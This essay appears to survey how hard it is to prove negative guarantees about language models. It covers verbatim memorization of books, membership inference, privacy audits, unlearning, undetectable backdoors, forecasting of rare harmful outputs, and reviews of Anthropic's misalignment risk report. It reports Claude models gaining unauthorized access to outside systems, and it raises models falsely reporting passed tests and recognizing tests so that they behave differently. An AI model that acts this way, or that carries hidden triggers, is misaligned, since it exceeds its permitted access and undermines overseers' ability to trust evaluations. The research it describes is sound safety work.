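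The researchers first had to remove quotations from the newer books. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025), for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in Llama's training data.

Researchers compared Llama 3.1 70B's scores for Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with its scores for *The Secret of Secrets* (2025), from the same series. The threshold for memorization was a probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token suffix, an average of about 38% per token, and no passage of the newer book exceeded it. By this measure, Llama has memorized 68.5% of Brown's older novel, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one passage of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct* exceeded the threshold.

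These thresholds don't come with a certified false-alarm rate, since another newer book might contain a passage with a higher score. But the result for *The Da Vinci Code* doesn't depend much on the exact threshold, since 55.6% of the book still passes one that is 100,000 times stricter.

Most of this text would never appear in an output. By the formula for repeated tries, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and a tester can produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* counted as memorized by Llama falls from 68.5% to 12.3% for exact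 copies, and is 18.7% if up to five edits are allowed.

The 12.3% figure is closer to what a determined user could obtain, and probably closer to what American courts would count as a copy in the model, if they take the functional view that Lemley and Cooper expect. The 68.5% figure better measures how much information about the book the weights contain, which matters if someone later finds a better way to extract it. The limit of 100,000 attempts assumes random sampling, but the search that Cooper and colleagues designed for near-verbatim copies can find some low-probability passages with about as much computation as generating 20 outputs.

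### Copies that a test misses

The matched comparison limits false alarms but not missed copies. A passage below the threshold may still be memorized, and a longer prompt might reveal the memorization, as happened with *Beloved*.

A looser definition of a copy can also reverse the result. When Cooper and colleagues searched for near-verbatim copies, they found passages that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly but more than an 85% chance of reproducing with a few edits.

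Sampling too few outputs can also miss copying. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 7B produced a near-verbatim copy about 1% of the time. A sample of 20 outputs contained no copies, which would happen about four times in five at that rate. A search that took about as much computation found near-verbatim versions of the passage whose combined probability made up most of that 1%.

Researchers usually set a high threshold for counting an output as memorized because they consider a false claim of memorization worse than a missed case. This makes sense for someone trying to prove that a model copied a work, but it is the wrong choice for a developer trying to prove the opposite, since a stricter threshold makes any model appear to copy less.

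### What it means to find no copies

A test that finds no copies still allows for a small rate of copying, and the number of outputs determines how small. Suppose that a share r of all outputs of a certain kind contain a copy. If the outputs are independent, the chance that n of them contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the upper limit with 95% confidence:

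r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

OpenAI's expert in the news publishers' lawsuit found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. At 95% confidence, this result puts the copying rate below about 44 per million outputs, so a billion such outputs could still contain 44,000 copies. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the expert would have needed about three million outputs without a copy.

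The outputs were probably not independent, however, because they came from prompts about 710 articles, with roughly 96 outputs per article. If the model hasn't memorized an article, all 96 will be clean, and the other 95 add little to the first. A safer calculation treats each article as one trial. With 710 trials, the share of articles that the model would copy under this test could be as high as 0.4%. If the 710 were a random sample of the 10.8 million articles in the case, that could be as many as 45,000 articles.

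The smaller number can be far too low. Suppose the model has memorized 0.3% of the articles, and half of its outputs about those articles contain a copy. The overall rate is then 1,500 copies per million outputs, 34 times the limit of 44. Yet a random sample of 710 articles would include none of the memorized ones about 12% of the time, and in those cases none of the 68,000 outputs would contain a copy.

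The limit also applies only to copies the test can detect. If a search for exact wording finds half of all copies, the limit for all copies is twice as high, at 88 per million.

Collecting more outputs from one kind of prompt can't show whether a model copies in response to other kinds. OpenAI's expert did recover some text when he tried much harder with 19 articles. Google found no copying when it tested VaultGemma on about a million randomly chosen training passages, which puts the upper limit on the copying rate at about 3 per million for passages chosen that way. But the model completed 7.6% of the often-repeated passages that Diwan and colleagues tested.

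Similar arithmetic applies when a search finds a few copies. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in an October 2026 filing, again cited its expert's count of 24 copies of news articles in 20 million conversations. That is 1.2 per million, but allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be as high as about 1.7. For the 14 book copies, the observed rate is 0.7 per million and the upper limit is about 1.1. Chance is therefore a minor source of uncertainty in the logs.

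### Guessing what was in the training data

Membership inference means guessing whether a particular item was in a model's training data. In principle, it could provide much stronger evidence of the absence of copying than an extraction test. As Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, if it is impossible to tell whether an item was in the data, it is also impossible to extract it from the model. But a tester can only show that a particular attack failed, and the available attacks are weak on large language models.

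The strongest attacks train many extra models, called reference models, to learn how a model behaves with and without an item in its training data. This takes too much computing power for a model the size of a commercial chatbot. Attacks that skip the reference models do little better than random guessing, according to Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*.

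Researchers ran one of the strongest attacks for detecting whether an item was in a model's training data. They tested it on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and trained the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack did better than chance, but in practical settings it ranked a training item above an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

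Cooper and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that most training text leaves too little trace to identify. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their test identified only about 2.7% of 5,000 Wikipedia passages known to be in OLMo 2 32B's training data. *Killer Instinct* was in Llama's training data, yet its scores were practically indistinguishable from those of a book published later. If a test finds no trace of a book, the developer may never have used it, or the model may have retained little of it.

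A successful attack can be misleading too. To test a finished model, researchers have to compare items that were in its training data with items that weren't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. If the training articles are from 2023 and the others are from 2025, a program could separate them by the events they mention, without learning anything about the model. This may partly explain why the attack Marek and colleagues used did better than their strictest privacy guarantee seemed to allow.

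*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) compares auditing a finished model to running an observational study rather than a clinical trial. When researchers randomly choose which items to include in training, any difference they later find between included and excluded items must come from the training. With a finished model, they have to estimate how much of the difference would have existed anyway and correct for it. The paper proposes ways to do this, but they rest on assumptions that random selection avoids.

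Membership inference is also an imperfect measure of copying, because it tests whether an item was in the training data rather than whether the model can reproduce it. An attack can succeed on an item that the model cannot recite, as happened with book passages that the Hubble models had seen only a few times. An attack that does little better than chance on average could also correctly identify a few passages that the model has memorized completely.

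### Audits of private training

Membership inference is more useful for checking a claim of differential privacy. The privacy proof gives an upper limit on how much a model can reveal about one record. An attack gives a lower limit, because the model must reveal at least as much as the attack detects. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, either the proof or the code is wrong.

The basic audit trains many models with a certain record and many without it, then has an attack guess which are which. Let t be the share of models trained with the record that the attack correctly flags, and f the share of models trained without it that the attack wrongly flags. The privacy bound requires t to be at most e^ε × f + δ, so:

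ε ≥ ln((t − δ) / f)

Tramèr and colleagues audited a training method called backpropagation clipping. Its published code trained a model to recognize handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy at a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the previous state of the art. They took one picture of a digit, gave it the wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They then trained 100,000 models with this picture in the data and 100,000 without it. An attack based only on each model's error on the picture flagged 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second as having trained on it.

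That is a ratio of 28 to 1, while an ε of 0.21 allows only about 1.2 to 1. After allowing for chance, the auditors concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The code mistakenly divided by the batch size once too often, which made the noise too small by a factor equal to the batch size, here 4,096. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the code. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other private training programs with very similar mistakes.

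The auditors could have rejected the claim with 99% confidence using only a thousand models, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. But they had tried 25 pictures and kept the one that leaked most. They point out that a failed attack would not have confirmed the guarantee, which must hold for every possible record.

Even a thousand training runs would be out of the question for a large language model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to use just one:

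1. Prepare a large number of canaries.
2. Flip a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data.
3. Train the model once.
4. Score each canary by how strongly the model seems to have learned it.
5. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not. Make no guess about the rest.
6. Count the correct guesses.

If δ is small enough to ignore, the privacy guarantee limits how often these guesses can be right:

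chance that a guess is correct ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

If each example had an even chance of being in the training data, an auditor guessing which ones were included can expect to be right at most 73% of the time at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 98% at ε = 4. If the auditor is right significantly more often than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false. The number of guesses also limits what an audit can detect. Getting 100 out of 100 right would show only that ε is at least about 3.5, because a model with that ε would allow a perfect score 5% of the time. An audit of 100 guesses therefore could not show that a model's true ε was 8.

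Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a proved ε of at most 4 and found, with 95% confidence, that ε was at least 1.8. The true value therefore probably lies between 1.8 and 4, but the audit can't show whether the gap comes from a loose upper bound or a weak attack. The attack had access to the weights at every step of training, which an outsider would not have. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

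*UniAud* (2025) reports that audits based on a single training run are less able to detect leaks than audits that train many models, especially when the single run includes many canaries. The developer also has to plant the canaries before training begins, so an outsider can't audit a finished chatbot this way. The outsider can use only the observational approach, which has the problems of comparison already described.

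Complicated software is also hard to audit. According to *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), most audits check only a program's inputs and outputs, but modern privacy-preserving algorithms chain together many parts, so an audit may reveal an error without showing where it is. The paper proposes also examining the parts inside the program, which should make errors easier to find and fix.

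### What each clean result rules out

The table assumes that each test was carried out correctly and found nothing.

| Kind of test | What a clean result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy continuation per passage | An exact copy from that prompt with greedy decoding | Other prompts, random sampling, near-verbatim copies |
| Exact probability of a passage in an open-weight model | Frequent exact copies from that prompt with the decoding rule tested | Other prompts and decoding rules, near-verbatim copies |
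| A sample of n independent outputs | Copying in more than about 3/n of similar outputs, with 95% confidence | Rarer copying, other kinds of prompt, copies the test can't recognize |
| Matched comparison | Very little, since passages below the threshold may still be memorized | Memorization that other prompts or a less strict threshold would reveal |
| Membership inference | Easy identification of the tested items by that attack | Stronger attacks, a few fully memorized items hidden by a low average |
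| Audit of private training | Leaks of the tested records that are large enough for that attack to detect | Stronger attacks, records that leak more, errors the attack doesn't expose |

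## What this shows about proving that an AI system will not do something

A negative guarantee is a claim that a system will not do a particular thing, such as copy its training data. Developers would also like to show that a model has no hidden trigger that changes its behavior, no longer has dangerous knowledge it once learned, or doesn't deceive its users. All three are harder to test for than verbatim copying.

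### Why copying is easier to check

A model can copy only what was in its training data, so the forbidden outputs form a finite list that a program can check any output against. For a few models, such as OLMo 2, the training data are public, so researchers can also measure how often a test raises a false alarm.

| Guarantee | Can a tester list the forbidden outputs? | Can a program recognize them? | Are there known cases for checking the test? |
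|---|---|---|---|
| No verbatim copying | Yes, from the training data | Yes | Yes, if the training data are public |
| No hidden trigger | Usually not, because both the trigger and its effect are unknown | Only if the tester knows what effect to look for | Only triggers that researchers planted themselves |
| No dangerous knowledge after unlearning | No, because there are countless ways to state a fact | Partly, with exam questions | Yes, in experiments that also train a model without the knowledge |
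| No deception | No | Rarely, because a false answer may be an ordinary error | Mostly models that researchers trained to deceive |

Deception is the hardest case. Suppose a model reports that a program passed its tests when it failed them. To call this deception, a tester has to show more than that the report is false, and has no stored text to compare it with. Tests of deception also often need a staged situation, which a model may respond to differently than a real one, whereas a test of copying can use the prompts that a user would type.

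Even for copying, these advantages shrink when the copy is a loose retelling or the training data are secret.

### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Unlearning means removing specific knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The usual test is to ask the model questions about the subject. A low score shows that the model doesn't give the answers, but the information may still be in its weights. Novels remained in the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which reproduced them again after fine-tuning on another author's books, and pictures remained in image models after pruning.

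Studies of factual knowledge have found the same thing. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger trained "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on other supposedly lost facts that couldn't be worked out from the first set. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the information was still in the weights.

Unlearned knowledge can also return by accident. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities left models with 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. When they stored the weights with only 4 bits each, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. These methods change the weights very little, and storing weights with fewer bits rounds them, which can undo a small change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to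 0.49, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.5.

Leaving the knowledge out from the start works better. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted relearning the subject through as many as 300 million tokens of further training on such text, far more than models treated after training could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A developer also has to find all the relevant text before training, which is the same problem that altered copies cause for deduplication.

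### Triggers that testing cannot find

With unlearning, the tester at least knows which subject to ask about. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some hidden triggers cannot be detected by any practical test. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The classifier works well on every application the bank tries. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

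The first construction works for any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The altered details contain a signature, and the classifier checks for one. If it finds no valid signature, it gives the same answer as the original classifier. Finding even one input on which the two classifiers differ is therefore about as hard as forging a signature.

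If a signature has 256 bits and only one value is valid, a random guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. A billion clean tests would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in a billion similar inputs set off the trigger. That bound would be correct, but it would not protect the bank from someone who has the key.

Someone who can read the classifier's weights might notice the signature check. A second construction, for certain simple classifiers, avoids this weakness. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. No efficient program can then distinguish the result from an honestly trained classifier, even with access to the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution.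 Much of modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues give a comparable construction for small neural networks with a single hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

None of this shows that current chatbots have such triggers. The construction that withstands inspection covers only simple classifiers, and both constructions require a dishonest trainer. But if the assumptions hold, no efficient test can certify every classifier as free of triggers, so a customer who doesn't trust the company that supplied a model can't make up for that by testing more.

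*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging theorem about attackers with less control, who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. The model has to learn the trigger's rule from those examples, so the rule can't be too hard to learn. A defender with as many labeled examples could repeat the training and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every trigger that worked.

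However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't automatically provide them. The theorem is therefore more useful to an investigator who has already seen the trigger work than to a tester who has found nothing. It also doesn't contradict the earlier result, in which the attacker controls the random numbers or the weights.

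Goldwasser and colleagues suggest some ways to disable a trigger without finding it. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Brief further training may not help, because the signature-based trigger can survive it. The customer could also check the training instead of the finished model, by supplying the random numbers and requiring the company to prove it followed the procedure. This takes considerably more computation than the training alone, and it doesn't help a customer who also needs the company to design the procedure.

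Differential privacy's guarantee likewise comes from how the model was trained, not from tests of the finished model, so the customer still has to trust the developer's code.

### Forecasting rare behavior

A developer who can't rule out a behavior can try to estimate how often it will occur. This is difficult because a typical test uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular chatbot answers billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to extrapolate from one to the other:

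1. Collect a sample of the queries the model will receive, such as 1,000 requests for dangerous information.
2. For each query, find the probability p that the model gives the unwanted response, even if it almost always refuses.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest.
4. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

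A straight line means that the exponent of p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Extending the line gives a probability of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. Even if the model refused every request in the test, the forecast is that some later query will succeed fairly often.

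When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 72% across all the sample sizes and models in their main misuse test. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. Underestimating the risk is the dangerous kind of error, and the method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method they tested it against.

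Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they tested, and they assumed that users would keep sending the same kinds of queries. They did not study people who change their approach after seeing how the model responds. Their method also assumes that the risk rises smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. A signature-based trigger breaks this assumption because it takes effect on every query with a signature and on no others.

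Measuring the probabilities is itself difficult. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. When they took one greedy response per request, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 random responses per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

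Some of that increase could come from errors by the program that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would appear to produce at least one harmful answer. A search for long verbatim copies is much less prone to such errors.

To avoid generating so many responses, Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration:

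estimated probability = average of h(x) × (original model's probability of x) / (altered model's probability of x)

Here x is a response from the altered model, and h(x) is 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20% of the altered model's responses are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of those. The estimate is then 0.2 / 2,000, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability of that size. But it can miss kinds of harmful response that the altered model rarely produces. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, much as the length of the prompt affects how much of a book a model recites.

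### Anthropic's risk report

AI companies now try to rule out much broader problems than copying. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. A misaligned model is one that acts toward goals its developer didn't intend. The report bases this argument on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the particular training the current models went through, and tests of the models themselves. It says each of these shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

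Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. If the four were independent and each divided the odds of misalignment by three, together they would divide the odds by 81. But if all four assumed that models behave the same way in tests as in use, an error in that assumption could undermine them all. Anthropic lists this among the limitations, saying that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

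METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. An extraction test has the same weakness if nobody knows how many copies it would miss.

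The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, a staff survey was too small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the basis of the report alone, but later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In a March review, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about whether a model's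 awareness of being tested had weakened the results.

The most informative evidence may also be secret. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers. That may be true, but outsiders can't check the conclusion the way they can repeat an extraction test on Llama.

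Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" such claims. Companies don't state them in a form that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. Researchers who study copying had similar trouble until they agreed on details such as how long a match must be and which text to compare against, and some of that trouble remains.

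### Searching records for known incidents

Companies can also search their records for harmful behavior, as the experts in the OpenAI lawsuits searched chat logs for copies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. In July, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were supposed to work in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

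The scan had left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four is a useful but weak check. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find four out of four about 5% of the time. The company also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. Testers who look for copied text can run a much better check by adding thousands of known passages to the records and counting how many the search finds.

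### What regulators and courts require

Institutions have to decide how much proof is enough. Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Both the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must be insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

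This standard does not require certainty, but a low rate of reproduction in ordinary use is not enough to meet it, because it also covers people who are trying to extract data. It does not specify how small a chance must be to count as "insignificant." Even a one-in-a-million chance per query matters if someone can make a million queries. The opinion also says that regulators should judge each model separately, and it lists kinds of attack that a developer should test. A developer can therefore offer failed attacks as evidence, although stronger attacks might still succeed.

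Courts hearing copyright cases have not yet agreed on what to look for. In the Munich case, the court had evidence that ChatGPT's outputs contained the song lyrics. The London ruling on Stable Diffusion concerned Getty's photographs, so it doesn't show that the model contains no copies at all. Both decisions came from trial courts, so neither binds higher courts.

Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court decided the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI, in India's first decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material is infringement. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the result a narrow escape for OpenAI. The distinction between memory and retrieval matters for proof in any country, because text that a chatbot fetches from the web is not evidence of what its weights contain.

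American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy. Lemley and Cooper expect them to adopt a functional test, but consider that unsatisfying as policy and suggest changing the law. A test based on how easily someone can extract a work is practical, but its result can change without any change to the model. A book that was hard to extract last year may be easy to extract now if someone has published a better prompt.

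### When a low rate is enough

A guarantee can be useful without being absolute. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that courts should look at a model's outputs "under realistic conditions" to judge whether training transforms the original works. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, prepared the brief in October for the OpenAI lawsuits and supports neither side. In his view, copying inside a machine is fair use if it doesn't communicate the author's original expression to a new audience or significantly harm the author's market.

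By that standard, the low rates of copying in ChatGPT's logs matter more than the maximum amount of text an expert can extract from a model. This seems reasonable when the harm is lost sales, since the total harm from short copies grows roughly in proportion to their number. A developer can measure the rate, state an upper limit for it and compensate the owners if it is too high.

This approach is much less suitable when a single occurrence could do grave harm. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a catastrophic response occurs less than once in a billion uses. It would need about three billion independent tests without a catastrophic response, all representative of real use and judged without error. If the company expected ten billion uses, even that result would allow up to ten catastrophes, which may be impossible to compensate for.

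The approach also fails when users are adversarial. An average over ordinary conversations gives little weight to the one person in a million who searches for the worst prompt, and that person can share the prompt once it works. "Realistic conditions" should include such people whenever they have a strong reason to try, as a thief looking for bank passwords does. To protect a password, a developer would need a limit that holds for every prompt, or would have to leave the password out of the training data.
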